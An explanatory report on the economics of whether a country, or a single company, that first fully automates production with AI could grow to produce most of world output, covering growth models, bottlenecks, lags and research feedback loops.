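# Could the first country to automate its economy outgrow the rest of the world?

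## What the question is and the economics it needs

Some researchers who study advanced artificial intelligence (AI) think that one country could come to dominate the world economy through growth alone, without conquest. They think AI systems and robots may come to do nearly all the work that people do now, and that the first country to reach that point might then grow so much faster than the others that it produces most of the world's output. In this report, that country is the leader, and all other countries combined are the rest of the world. The leader outgrows the rest of the world if growth alone raises its share of world output to far more than half.

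No country is close to producing 90% of world output today. At market exchange rates, the United States produces about a quarter and China about a sixth. World output in 2025 was about $118 trillion, according to the International Monetary Fund's *Statistical Appendix* (2026), of which the United States produced roughly $30 trillion and all other countries roughly $89 trillion. To reach 90%, the United States would have to produce nine times as much as all other countries combined. That would take about $800 trillion a year, or 27 times its current output, if the other countries' output stayed the same, and 54 times if their output doubled in the meantime. China starts from a smaller share and would have to outgrow the others by a factor of about 45.

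### Where the question comes from

The older version of the idea concerns power in general. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that an actor has a "decisive strategic advantage" when its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that this doesn't require a sudden leap by a single AI project, as many readers had thought. He supposed that AI would bring something like the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed, with many competing projects, and still put the chance that one project would become able to take over at 30% or more. He reasoned that a great power 30 years ahead of everyone else in the industrial era could have beaten the whole world, so at the higher speed a lead of between about four months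 and three years might be enough. Some months later he found a mistake in the argument. He had treated a growing stock of secret ideas as a growing lead in time, but a lead in time shrinks when everyone speeds up, unless the leader makes a large part of the progress itself.

Tom Davidson shifted the question from conquest to growth in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. He asked what would happen after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the tasks people can do. He concluded that the leading country probably could outgrow the others, but only with a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. He called the essay speculative and noted that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth by much. Sytsma (2026) then gave the economic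 version its own name and a mathematical model in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the American research organisation RAND. He defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that economic feedbacks keep widening until the follower cannot restore the balance.

Governments have begun to ask a similar question. In January 2026 the White House, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence*, asked whether AI might bring a second "Great Divergence", the historians' name for the period when industrialising countries pulled away from the rest. The paper makes no forecast and focuses on what can be measured, such as investment in AI and its adoption in different countries, though it also describes American dominance in AI as the administration's aim.

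### Output and shares of output

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of all the final goods and services that a country produces in a year. Counting only final goods avoids counting the same thing twice. The loaf that a household buys is included, but the flour that the baker bought is not, because the price of the loaf already covers it. GDP is a yearly flow, like a salary, whereas wealth is the stock of houses, factories and machines that a country has built up. Davidson, in the Forethought essay, puts the world's productive physical capital at around $400 trillion, more than three years of world output.

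A country's share of world output is its GDP divided by the GDP of all countries, and it depends on the prices used. Converting every country's GDP into dollars at market exchange rates makes poorer countries look small, because a haircut or a month's rent costs less there. Purchasing power parity (PPP) instead values output everywhere at common prices. On that basis world output in 2025 was about $210 trillion, and the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* gives China 19.6% of it and the United States 14.6%, whereas the United States has the larger share at market exchange rates. The growth needed to reach 90% also depends on the prices used. At PPP, the United States would have to outgrow everyone else by a factor of about 53, and China by a factor of about 37.

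### What a country makes its output from

Economists describe how a country turns inputs into output with a production function, a formula with machines, labour and know-how on one side and output on the other. Sytsma uses a standard one, the Cobb-Douglas function:

Y = K^α × (X × L)^(1−α)

Here Y is output and K is capital, the stock of machines, buildings and other equipment. L is labour, and X is technology, the know-how that makes each hour of labour more productive. The exponent α, which is between 0 and 1, is the share of output that goes to the owners of capital. A common value for rich economies is about one third, and the examples below use it.

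If a country doubles its machines and changes nothing else, its output rises by 26% (a factor of 2^(1/3)), because the same workers now have to look after twice as many machines. If it doubles both machines and workers, output doubles. Doubling know-how (X) has the same effect on output as doubling the number of workers (L).

This is why a national economy has been hard to enlarge without limit. A country can build more machines out of its own output, but it cannot build more workers, and adding machines alone brings steeply diminishing returns. To raise output 27-fold with the same workforce and know-how, a country would need 27³, or nearly 20,000, times as many machines. The United States has 4.3% of the world's people, by the IMF's count, and at common prices it produces about four times as much per head as the rest of the world. To produce 90% of world output, it would need to produce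 about 200 times as much per head as the rest of the world.

Full automation would turn L from a given into a reproducible input, meaning one that the economy can produce more of. If AI systems and robots can do every task that production needs, the country can add labour by building more of them. Sytsma writes L as the sum of human labour and AI labour, with a factor for how much work one AI agent does compared with one person.

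The formula treats output as a single good, but an economy needs roads, chipmaking machines, solar panels and robots all at once, and no country today makes all of them. Davidson acknowledges this, and it is why trade and raw materials matter so much to the argument.

### Growth rates and shares

An economy grows exponentially when its output rises by the same percentage every year. Recent growth in rich countries has looked roughly like this, with output doubling about every 30 years. The IMF doesn't expect much change soon. In October 2026 it forecast 2027 growth of 2.3% for the United States, 4% for China and 3.4% for the world (Business Standard, *Global economy nears limits of resilience as energy squeeze persists*, 2026).

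If two countries grow exponentially at the same rate, their shares of their combined output never change, however high that rate is, so being ahead does not by itself make a country's share grow. The Forethought essay gives the example of the United States and Britain, whose GDPs stand at about eight to one. If both economies double over 30 years, the eight becomes sixteen and the one becomes two. The gap doubles from seven to fourteen, but the ratio is still eight to one.

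If one country keeps growing faster than the rest of the world, its share of world output will rise. The table shows how many years a leader that starts with 25% of world output would take to reach 50%, 90% and 99%, assuming the rest of the world grows at 3% a year.

| Leader's growth per year | Years to 50% | Years to 90% | Years to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | never | never | never |
| 5% | 57 | 171 | 296 |
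| 10% | 17 | 50 | 87 |
| 30% | 5 | 14 | 24 |

The arithmetic is easier with ratios than with shares. A leader with a quarter of world output produces one third as much as everyone else combined, a leader with half produces just as much, and a leader with 90% produces nine times as much. The ratio therefore has to triple for the leader to go from a quarter to a half, and triple twice more to go from a half to 90%. With constant growth rates, the second stretch takes twice as long as the first.

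Countries' growth rates can differ by several percentage points. Between 2008 and 2017, China's output grew by an average of 8.3% a year and America's by 1.6%, according to IMF data, so China's output nearly doubled relative to America's within ten years. The difference had narrowed to 2.9 points by 2025, and the IMF projects 1.5 points for 2031. China's fast growth came in large part from adopting techniques that richer countries had already developed, and a country has fewer of these left to adopt as it catches up.

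A country at the front has nobody to copy, so it needs another reason to grow faster than the rest, one that does not fade as its lead grows. The top growth rate in the table, 30% a year, is roughly ten times the world economy's current rate, and writers on AI call it explosive growth. At that rate, a lead of about 15 years would be enough to reach 90% of world output if the rest of the world kept growing at 3%. The assumption that the rest of the world stays at 3% is at least as doubtful as the assumption that the leader reaches 30%. Other countries would have strong reasons to automate too, and once they did, the leader would be back in the top row of the table unless something kept its growth rate higher. Davidson's answer is faster-than-exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself rises as an economy gets bigger.

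### What dominance means here

The usual word for the end state is hegemony, which here means only that one country makes most of the world's goods and services and has most of the income that buys them. In international politics the word often implies leadership, where a strong state writes the rules and gets others to accept them.

A country that outgrew the rest of the world could outbid everyone else combined for anything for sale. It could also build a powerful military with a small share of its income. If it produced 90% of world output and spent 5% of that on its armed forces, the rest of the world would have to spend 45% of its own output to match it.

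A country's output can differ from its purchasing power, because GDP counts a factory's production where the factory stands, while the profits go to its owner, who may live abroad. Davidson imagines American AI systems instructing German workers in German factories. The output would count toward German GDP, but how much of the income stayed in Germany would depend on how hard American AI companies had to compete. A company with no rivals could charge nearly all that its services were worth, while competition among several companies might leave most of the gain in Germany.

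A country that produced even 90% of the world's output would have the capacity to dominate other countries, but it might not choose to. Sytsma distinguishes this "structural capacity for dominance" from the political intent to exercise it. Kokotajlo drew the same distinction for military power, and thought that a project able to take over the world might choose instead to help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AGI projects. Other countries might also respond while they still could. Davidson deliberately leaves out the possibility that they would use force to stop a country from pulling ahead, so his conclusion is about what growth would make possible if nobody used force.

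### The conditions, in order

Several conditions must hold for a country to go from a quarter of world output to nine tenths through growth alone, and each depends on the ones before it.

1. Automation has to be nearly complete. If production still needs people for some tasks, or needs land or ore that nobody can make, that input can become the bottleneck and hold back all the others.
2. Growth has to accelerate, and the leader's growth has to stay well above everyone else's. Automation that raised growth everywhere by the same amount would leave shares where they were.
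3. Other countries have to be slow to copy. Davidson points to DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese AI model whose makers copied and improved on the training techniques of American companies.
4. The terms of trade, the price of what a country sells abroad relative to what it buys there, must not hand too much of the gain to others. Countries that trade freely also grow more like one large economy. If the United States kept its 25% and everyone had the same technology, the other 75% could trade among themselves and outgrow it, which is why Davidson thinks that a leader first needs more than half of world output.
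5. The leader has to secure the minerals, energy and equipment that it cannot produce at home. Semiconductors are the plainest case, since their production is spread over many countries and no single one could take it over without a large loss of output at first.
6. Its government has to want the result and be able to pursue it. American companies would compete to sell AI services and robots abroad, and a government set on dominance would have to forbid many of those sales. Each ban would make the country poorer for a time while raising its share of what the world produced later.

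## Output without workers: what then limits the size of a national economy

The size of a country's workforce limits its output today, because the country can build more machines but not more workers. Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, gives the example of laptops. A billion good laptops, given to the workers who could use them best, would raise world output, but once there were ten billion, another billion would make little difference.

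Machines also wear out, and the more of them a country has, the more of its output goes into replacing old ones. Suppose a country invests a quarter of its output, loses 5% of its machines each year, and keeps the same workers and know-how. With the exponent of one third used above, its stock of machines grows until it is worth five years of output, when investment only replaces what wears out and growth stops. If the country then doubled its investment to half of its output, its output would rise by about 41% and then stop growing again. According to *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023; revised version in the *Annual Review of Economics*, 2026), rich countries have escaped this limit by making each worker more productive, at about 2% a year since the Industrial Revolution.

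The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. If the elasticity between machines and workers is below one, the two are complements, like lorries and drivers, and the scarcer one limits output. If it is above one, adding machines alone can keep output growing. Trammell and Korinek put today's elasticity at one or less and ask what would happen if AI raised it above one.

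### When machines can do every task

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, divide all work into very small tasks and rank them by how much computing a machine needs to do each one. In their model, people can do every task, while machines can do only those below a certain difficulty, which rises as computing improves. The tasks are complements, so the economy needs some of each.

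Whether workers are scarce then depends on how many tasks machines can do and how many machines there are. Korinek and Suh count in units of equipment that can each replace one worker. Workers stay scarce as long as each automated task has more machines than each human task has people. If there are 10 machines per worker, workers stop being scarce only when machines can do 10 tasks out of 11, or about 91%. After that, some people do work that machines could do just as well, and output becomes a simple sum:

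Y = A × (K + L)

K and L now count machines and workers, and A is what one of either produces in a year. As the machines multiply, the workers become a negligible part of the sum, and output is close to A × K. Economists call this an AK economy. Doubling the machines now doubles output, whereas under the older formula it added 26%. The growth rate follows from how many machines the country builds and how many it loses:

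growth = s × A − δ

Here s is the share of output that the country invests in new machines, and δ is the share of machines that wears out each year. Trammell and Korinek read A as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. Population does not appear in the formula, so two countries that invested the same share in equally good machines would grow at the same rate, even if one had 5 million people and the other 500 million.

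Korinek and Suh's best-known result, growth of 18% a year under full automation, comes from this formula. They set A at 0.5, so $2 of machines produces $1 of output a year, and they set wear at 10% a year. They calculate that a household would save 56% of output if machines earned that much. Half of 56% is 28%, and subtracting 10 points for wear leaves 18%.

The result depends heavily on the saving rate. With the same machines and the same wear, a country that invested 25% of its output would grow by only 2.5% a year. In *Catch-up growth after AI*, Latham-Proença (2026) borrows the 18% for a model of how poorer countries would fare. He calculates that a country with 25% investment and 5% wear would need an A of 0.92 to grow at 18%. He says he has no credible estimate of A for an economy of robots, data centres, power systems and mines, and that the 18% is a benchmark and not his forecast.

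Korinek and Suh simulated four cases, all starting from an economy in which machines do about 61% of tasks and there are 4.6 machines per worker.

| Scenario | What machines can do | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining human tasks each year, never all of them | Output grows by about 2% a year and wages rise with it |
| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | Wages rise a little, then collapse; growth settles at 18% a year |
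| Aggressive AGI | Every task within 5 years | Wages collapse after about 3 years and growth takes off sooner |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks soon, but a long tail stays human | Wages collapse, then recover from about year 9 as workers become scarce again |

The last case matters most for a country that hopes to grow without limit. With 4.6 machines per worker, workers stop being scarce once machines can do 82% of tasks. With 99 machines per worker, machines must be able to do 99% of tasks. A country can therefore have enough workers for some years and then run short again because it has built so many machines.

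Trammell and Korinek add that a country may need to automate only the making of machines for its machine stock to grow rapidly. If machines could build more machines unaided while consumer goods still needed people, the machine stock could grow by 18% a year and consumption by about 6%, on the one-third exponent. They treat this as a special case, since consumption would grow more slowly still if people were harder to replace. A country could therefore come to have most of the world's machinery while its living standards rose much more slowly than its machine stock.

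### How small could the leader be?

Suppose a country starts with $1 trillion of machines and the rest of the world has $400 trillion, the Forethought essay's estimate of the world's productive capital. The country's machines double every year, while the rest of the world's grow by 3% a year. After nine years the country has $512 trillion and the others have about $522 trillion, and it catches up within two weeks. A year later it has nearly twice as much as everyone else combined, and a little over twelve years from the start it has 90% of the world's machines. This calculation doesn't depend on the country's population. Starting with a tenth as much, $100 billion, would add only about three and a half years.

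The doubling time matters a great deal. If the machines grew by 18% a year, the country would need 44 years to draw level. To double them every year with Korinek and Suh's saving and wear, each machine would have to produce about 1.4 times its own value in a year, nearly three times what they assume. (With machines that productive, the country's output would pass everyone else's in the seventh year, before its machine stock did.)

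The result also requires the rest of the world's stock of machines to keep growing at only 3% a year. If the other countries began doubling their machines every year just three years after the leader did, the leader would have $8 trillion of machines to their $437 trillion when they started, and its share would stay just under 2%. The example also assumes that the country can make every machine it needs and faces no shortages of land, ore or energy. Finally, it assumes that a dollar buys the same machines everywhere, though the price of machines that could copy themselves in a year would probably fall fast.

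Kokotajlo has argued that even a small country could outgrow the rest of the world. He imagines Israel six months ahead of everyone else in an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems take over AI research and improve very quickly. Israel would sell software, drugs, films and consulting to the rest of the world and spend the income on minerals and equipment. Its factories would be producing advanced robots while the United States was still converting its first factories. Kokotajlo thinks Israel could pass half of world output before the others caught up, if output is weighted by its usefulness for further growth and nobody attacks or blockades the country. He grants that this scenario is unlikely, and that a United States with more than ten times Israel's computing power would probably close the gap quickly.

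A country that started with $1 trillion of machines and had six months to reach $400 trillion would have to double them about every three weeks. Kokotajlo's weighting would allow slower growth, since old factories might count for little, but Davidson thinks it is hard to know whether machines would double even every three months so soon after an intelligence explosion. He finds it likelier if the explosion comes late, after robotics has improved. He also asks why the gains would stay in Israel. An Israeli AI company would find far more trading partners abroad than at home, and foreign governments could tax what it made on their soil. Firms with scarce know-how, such as ASML, the Dutch maker of the machines that print advanced chips, could demand a large share of the profits. Kokotajlo answers that a company with much better AI could buy such a firm, hire away its staff or go to its suppliers.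 That doesn't answer Davidson's point about where the factories are. Unless the company and the state acted as one, Israel would outgrow the world only if the company did so by itself.

Davidson examines the case of a single company in an appendix to the Forethought essay. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI, then more than half of the world's physical capital before its rivals caught up. Spending $1 trillion a year, more than the US government spends on physical capital, would not buy nearly enough. Davidson therefore supposes that the company acquires $1 trillion of machines with nine months of its lead left. If the stock of machines doubled every month, it would be worth $512 trillion at the end, compared with everyone else's $400 trillion of physical capital.

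He would bet against such fast doubling straight after AGI. He estimates a doubling time of about a year, which would leave the company with about $1.7 trillion at the end of the nine months. In a later note he called the case more plausible, because he now thinks the company would by then have AI well beyond AGI. He also expects the government to have strong national security reasons to step in. Overall, he thinks a company could plausibly outgrow the world but probably won't. At his doubling time, the small country's prospects also look poor, because a six-month lead would let it expand its machine stock by only about 41% before others began.

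### Tasks that stay with people

Many economists doubt that machines will do every task, and even a few human tasks could bring back the old limit. Part of their reasoning is Baumol's cost disease. When some industries improve much faster than others, their products become cheap, and people spend a growing share of their income on everything else. The slow industries then make up most of the economy and determine how fast it grows. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a study of AI in research, traces this reasoning through recent work on AI. It reports that Aghion and colleagues (2017) found that hard-to-improve sectors keep growth bounded. Jones and Tonetti (2026) let machines do the work in both production and research, but with an elasticity of substitution between tasks below one, meaning that one task cannot easily replace another. The slow improvement of human labour therefore still slows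 growth. Jones calls the tasks that hold growth back weak links.

In Korinek and Suh's model, which sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.5, output cannot exceed A × L / h², however many machines the country builds. Here A is productivity, L is labor, and h is the share of tasks that only people can do. That share is 39% at the start of their simulations, when unlimited machines would raise output by only about half. If it were 10%, the ceiling would be about 23 times the starting output, and at 1% it would be about 2,300 times.

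The United States would need 27 times its current output to produce 90% of the world's, even if other countries' output stood still. On these numbers, it could not get there if people still did a tenth of tasks. Its output would stop growing at about 12 times its starting level, because savers in the model stop adding machines when the returns become too low. This ceiling is proportional to the number of workers, so a country with four times as many would have a ceiling four times as high.

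These figures rest on one fixed elasticity. The real pattern is probably much more complex and will change over time, as *GATE* (2025), a paper on a simulation model of AI automation, notes of its own similar assumption. Latham-Proença uses an elasticity of one, which makes human tasks a milder constraint. In his calculator, growth rises to 18% a year if machines take over all the tasks people now do, 12.1% if they take over three quarters, and 7.7% if they take over half. He leaves the share open because he has no useful estimate of it. He suggests that as standard goods become cheap, people may spend more on things they value because a particular person provides them, such as care, teaching and live performance.

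The kind of work that still needs people matters as much as the amount. If people were needed only as judges, priests and musicians, machines could still build more machines, and the leading country's industry could outgrow everyone else's. If people were still needed in mines, chip plants or repair shops, that would slow the building of machines.

Others think the bottlenecks will be temporary. Trammell and Korinek point out that people have a finite set of abilities, so machines that matched all of them could also do any new job that people invented. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) argues that automating the last tasks removes the last bottlenecks, so it is hard to see how full automation could fail to bring explosive growth. The paper takes more seriously the possibility that automation will be slow, which could happen if the last tasks needed far more computing and data than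 the first ones. Davidson and colleagues (2026) found that very fast growth is possible even with bottlenecks if automation spreads quickly enough, though their result also depends on AI speeding up research.

The economist Daron Acemoglu is the best-known source of small estimates of AI's effect on output. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) compares his figure with three scenarios of its own for the years to 2030. In the modest scenario, American output in 2030 is 1.6% higher than it would have been without AI, slightly more than Acemoglu's estimate. In the extreme one, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, output is 32% higher, and the economy grows by 15% that year. The paper's model calculates the path of output from the share of tasks that AI affects, how widely firms use it, and the gain on each task. For example, if AI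 cut the cost of 5% of the economy's work by 15%, output would rise by roughly 0.75%.

The same model can thus give a small effect or a very large one, so we can learn little from Acemoglu's estimate about an economy in which machines did everything, though it does suggest how far away that economy may be. Even the extreme scenario leaves out rapid progress in robotics, which is largely why the model stops at 2030. Charles Jones, who made the weak-links argument, helped build the model, and the scenarios reflect that argument. In all three, automating research adds well under 1% to labour productivity by 2030, because research still needs physical work.

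### How much machines can do now

The computing power of Nvidia's AI chips has doubled about every ten months for six years, according to figures that Trammell and Korinek cite, which is about as fast as the worked example requires. But people and ordinary factories in many countries make those chips, and spending on all information-processing equipment is less than 2% of American GDP. The stock of chips has grown quickly because it is small enough to draw on the rest of the economy, while a country's whole stock of machines has nothing larger to draw on.

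Automation of physical work is further behind. Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026), in *Global Automation Atlas*, used a language model to judge whether existing technology could, under local conditions, take over a significant share of the labour in each of 18,797 work tasks in 124 countries. The share of tasks that met this test ranged from 3.3% in South Sudan to 61.6% in China. Physical work by machines accounted for about a quarter of the automatable tasks in high-income countries and about 5% in low-income ones.

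These scores are a language model's judgements of what would be feasible, not counts of installed robots. The scores for physical work in manufacturing are, however, higher in countries whose factories have more robots per worker. A task counts as open to automation even if machines could take over only part of it, so China's 61.6% is still a long way from an economy that runs without workers.

Garg and colleagues also found that automation is more feasible where firms already have machinery, digital records and connected systems. If that holds as AI improves, a country's existing factories will affect how soon it can do without workers. This would favour China and the United States over a small country with a few months' lead in AI.

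## How a small lead could grow into most of world output

In the Forethought essay, Davidson argues that growth after AGI would keep speeding up as an economy got bigger. The largest economy would then grow fastest, and its lead would widen.

He begins with a simplified case in which countries neither trade nor copy each other's technology. Each country pays for its machines out of its own output and makes its own discoveries.

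### Bigger economies growing faster

Davidson draws his charts from this formula:

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − k × Y0 × t)

Y0 is a country's initial output, t is the number of years elapsed, and k is a constant that is the same for every country. A country's growth rate at any moment is k times its output at that moment, so it doubles when output doubles. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth.

Suppose the leader starts with an output of 60 and a follower with 40, roughly the ratio between American and Chinese output at market exchange rates. If k is 0.0005, the leader initially grows at 0.0005 × 60, or 3% a year, and the follower at 2%. After 30 years, the leader's denominator has shrunk to 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, so its output is 600. The follower's denominator is 0.4, so its output is 100.

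| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's growth rate | Follower's growth rate | Leader's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 3% | 2% | 60% |
| 10 | 86 | 50 | 4.3% | 2.5% | 63% |
| 20 | 150 | 67 | 7.5% | 3.3% | 69% |
| 30 | 600 | 100 | 30% | 5% | 86% |
| 33 | 6,000 | 118 | 300% | 5.9% | 98% |

The leader's share barely moves for the first 20 years. Most of the change comes at the end, when the leader's output rises tenfold in three years while the follower's rises by 18%. Four months after year 33, the denominator in the leader's output formula reaches zero and its output becomes infinite, which economists call a singularity. No real economy can produce infinite output, so the curve can only describe the years before shortages of energy or materials slow the leader.

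The leader's share of output would also grow if both countries kept their starting growth rates of 3% and 2%, but far more slowly. After 33 years the leader would have 67% of the combined output, and it would need about 360 years to reach 98%.

The result depends on which country is larger at the start, and that depends on the prices used to compare them. At purchasing power parity, China's economy is about a third larger than America's, so the same formula would make China the leader. Growth depends on how many machines and how much research a country's output can buy, and neither purchasing power parity nor market exchange rates measure that exactly.

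This result depends even more on the two economies being separate. If they traded freely and shared every discovery, the growth rate of both would depend on their combined output of 100. Both would start growing at 5% and speed up together, so the ratio of their outputs would stay at three to two. Davidson later drops the assumption of separate economies, which is why he thinks a leader needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest.

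### A fixed lag and a widening gap

The follower in this example takes the same path as the leader, but 16 years and eight months later. That is how long its output takes to reach 60, the leader's starting level. The lag in years never changes, but the gap in output widens because the leader's output grows by a larger amount in each successive period of that length.

For any two countries on the same path, the ratio of their outputs is:

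leader's output / follower's output = e^(g × D)

D is the lag in years, g is the leader's average growth rate over the last D years, and e is about 2.718. The follower's output today is what the leader's was D years ago, so the ratio is the factor by which the leader has grown since then. The formula treats growth as continuous, so a 30% rate compounds to 35% over a year.

| Lag | Ratio at 3% growth | Ratio at 10% | Ratio at 30% | Ratio if output doubles every year |
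|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.03 | 1.11 | 1.35 | 2 |
| 5 years | 1.16 | 1.65 | 4.5 | 32 |
| 10 years | 1.35 | 2.7 | 20 | 1,024 |

In a footnote to the Forethought essay, Davidson imagines a leader whose economy is 50% larger than the follower's. At 3% growth, an economy takes 14 years to grow by half, so the follower is 14 years behind. If output later doubles every two years, the leader's economy doubles seven times in those 14 years, making it 128 times as large as the follower's and giving it more than 99% of their combined output. He concludes that output would eventually have to double every couple of years for one country to dominate in this way. He finds it plausible that at the limits of technology, machines and AI labour could double within weeks.

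A country with a shorter lead needs faster growth. To produce nine times as much as the follower, the leader has to double its output a little over three times within its lead time. That means doubling about every three years with a ten-year lead, every four months with a one-year lead, and every month with a three-month lead.

The lag stays fixed only if the follower has to take every step the leader took and spend as long on each. If copying saves time, the lag shrinks. Measured lags vary widely across technologies and countries.

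The lag formula also doesn't allow for countries that start at different sizes. ChatGDP, an economics blog whose author makes grants to help poorer countries catch up, uses a model that does. The model assumes that each country keeps its ordinary growth rate and gets the extra growth from AI some years after the leader. ChatGDP calculates that with a ten-year lag and 18% growth under full automation, average incomes in developing countries after 25 years would be about a fifth of what they would have been with no lag.

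As a rough calculation, suppose full automation raises growth from 3% to 18% in a country with a quarter of world output, and the rest of the world follows ten years later. The extra 15 points a year over ten years multiply the leader's output relative to everyone else's by e^1.5, or about 4.5, so its share rises from 25% to about 60%. With a lag of one year, its share rises to only 28%. In both cases the share stops rising once everyone is growing at 18%. To reach nine tenths with a ten-year lag, the leader would have to grow 33 points a year faster than the rest of the world. A one-time speed-up to 18% is therefore not enough to get there in ten years, and growth would have to keep accelerating or settle at a much higher rate.

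Some countries never catch up. ChatGDP notes that Britain's output per head was about five times Mali's in 1800 and is about 25 times Mali's today, although the techniques of the Industrial Revolution eventually spread around the world. Rasmus Andersen, commenting on a draft, pointed out that many countries still haven't fully adopted electricity or computers, and the author agreed that a fixed lag is probably too optimistic for the poorest countries. But a leader's share of world output depends mostly on how quickly the other large industrial economies follow, and they already have the factories, engineers and power grids that Mali lacks.

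### Why growth might keep accelerating

Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating production alone would raise the growth rate dramatically. The higher rate could still be constant, because growth in an economy of machines equals s × A − δ, where s is the share of output invested, A is the machines' productivity and δ is the rate at which they wear out. If s and δ stay the same, growth speeds up only when A rises. A rises through research, which people have done until now, and the number of researchers grows slowly. If machines also did research, a larger output would fund more of it, which would make every machine more productive and raise output again.

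The main opposing force is that ideas get harder to find. Later discoveries in a field tend to take more effort than early ones, so research has to keep growing just to keep progress steady. Whether growth accelerates depends on which force is stronger.

In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu write output as Y = A × K^β, where A is productivity, K is the stock of machines, and β measures how much output rises when the country adds machines. They take their estimate of how fast ideas get harder to find from work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020) on the American economy. On that estimate, productivity eventually rises in proportion to research effort raised to the power of 0.32, so doubling research makes the economy about 25% more productive. Growth accelerates if β and 0.32 add up to more than one.

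With full automation and no scarce inputs, β is one. Doubling the machines then doubles output, and the extra research adds another 25%, so output rises 2.5-fold. Because output rises by more than the inputs, the next doubling comes sooner. In today's economy β is about one third, so doubling both machines and research would raise output by only about 57%, and growth would slow down. Growth accelerates if β is above 0.68, which could happen even if land, ore and other things nobody can make accounted for nearly a third of production. This assumes that machines can partly make up for the scarce inputs, which a bottleneck would prevent.

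Growth can accelerate under Erdil and Besiroglu's condition, but much more slowly than on Davidson's curve. In their formula, the growth rate rises with output to the power of at most 0.32, so output has to grow nearly ninefold before the growth rate doubles. On Davidson's curve, output only has to double. The leader in the example took 30 years to go from 3% growth to 30%. On Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, that would take about 94 years, although an economy already growing at 18% through full automation would reach 30% in about seven.

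They also describe how growth could become explosive without better technology. Suppose $15,000 of computing hardware could do the work of one person, a figure based on a guess about how much computing the human brain does. A country that invested about a fifth of its output could then add AI workers fast enough to grow by 30% a year. That rate would be constant, so a rival that started out equal and automated five years later would settle at about a quarter of the leader's output.

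### Research that speeds up other research

Erdil and Besiroglu treated research as a single activity. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) divided it into sectors, where progress in one speeds up progress in the others. Better chips let a country run more AI researchers, who write better software, which makes the next chips easier to design. Davidson and colleagues call this the technological feedback loop. In a second, economic loop, higher output pays for more chips and more research. They show that growth becomes explosive, meaning that it keeps accelerating, when the two loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

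The paper's condition for explosive growth depends on the share of income that goes to workers, how quickly ideas get harder to find in each field, and the share of tasks that AI does. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about the paper, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues explain that growth would become explosive if AI did 13% of tasks in every sector. At 8%, the economy's steady growth rate would double, so the last few percentage points matter far more than the first few. Automating chip research contributes several times as much toward explosive growth as automating the production of final goods, because progress in chips has run into diminishing returns more slowly than progress elsewhere. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of tasks elsewhere led to a singularity within six years.

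These results look striking partly because the paper assumes that other inputs can always make up for a shortage of human work. The paper acknowledges this and adds that in an economy only just past the threshold, output might take many decades to reach a singularity. A low threshold would also help the rest of the world, because if a country needed to automate only 13% of tasks to join in the acceleration, others could do so soon after the leader.

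A leader could run the software loop alone more easily than the others, since it needs data centres and AI systems but no new factories. It is also the least certain to accelerate on its own. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that better software alone would sustain accelerating progress at about 50%, compared with about 65% for better chip technology alone and about 80% for producing more chips. A leader who wanted the strongest loop would therefore need the chip industry, which is spread over many countries.

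### How strong the feedback is now

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) try to measure the software loop with current data. They ask whether AI progress would keep speeding up if the number of researchers and the amount of computing stopped growing, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. The answer depends on the product of a chain of three effects.

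1. More research effort improves algorithms, so that training a model of a given ability takes less computing. The effort that goes into AI research and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year, so they assume that 1% more effort gives 1% more efficiency.
2. Better algorithms make models more capable. The Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests of AI models, rises by about 0.065 points for each 1% gain in efficiency.
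3. More capable models make researchers more productive. This effect is the hardest to measure.

If the product of the three is above one, each improvement leads to a larger one and progress accelerates. If it is below one, the effect fades. Given the first two numbers, the product reaches one only if each extra point on the index makes AI research about 15% more productive. Based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, the paper estimates that the figure has been around 9% since coding agents came out. That makes the product about 0.6, which is too low for self-sustaining acceleration. But the paper suggests that the figure has been rising lately and doesn't rule out that it will pass 15% soon.

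The estimate could be well off in either direction. It relies on surveys in which people report their own productivity, and the results range from 1.4 to about four times as much work done with AI. AI companies publish almost nothing about how they divide their research spending. Cunningham and colleagues also cite OpenAI's statement that the share of its research computing used by AI for internal coding grew 100-fold in six months. If research effort is growing that much faster and algorithms are not improving faster to match, the first effect is weaker than they assume and the threshold is higher.

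Some researchers doubt that millions of AI researchers would speed up progress as much as these models imply. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that extra researchers help only if the work can be split into useful tasks, done at the same time, and then recombined. Growth models usually assume that this is possible with any number of researchers. The author finds that implausible but still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that the usual model also lets quantity replace quality, so that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper therefore separates the share of research tasks that AI can do at all from how efficiently it does them.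 *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) adds that limited computing power for experiments and limited training data could also hold progress back.

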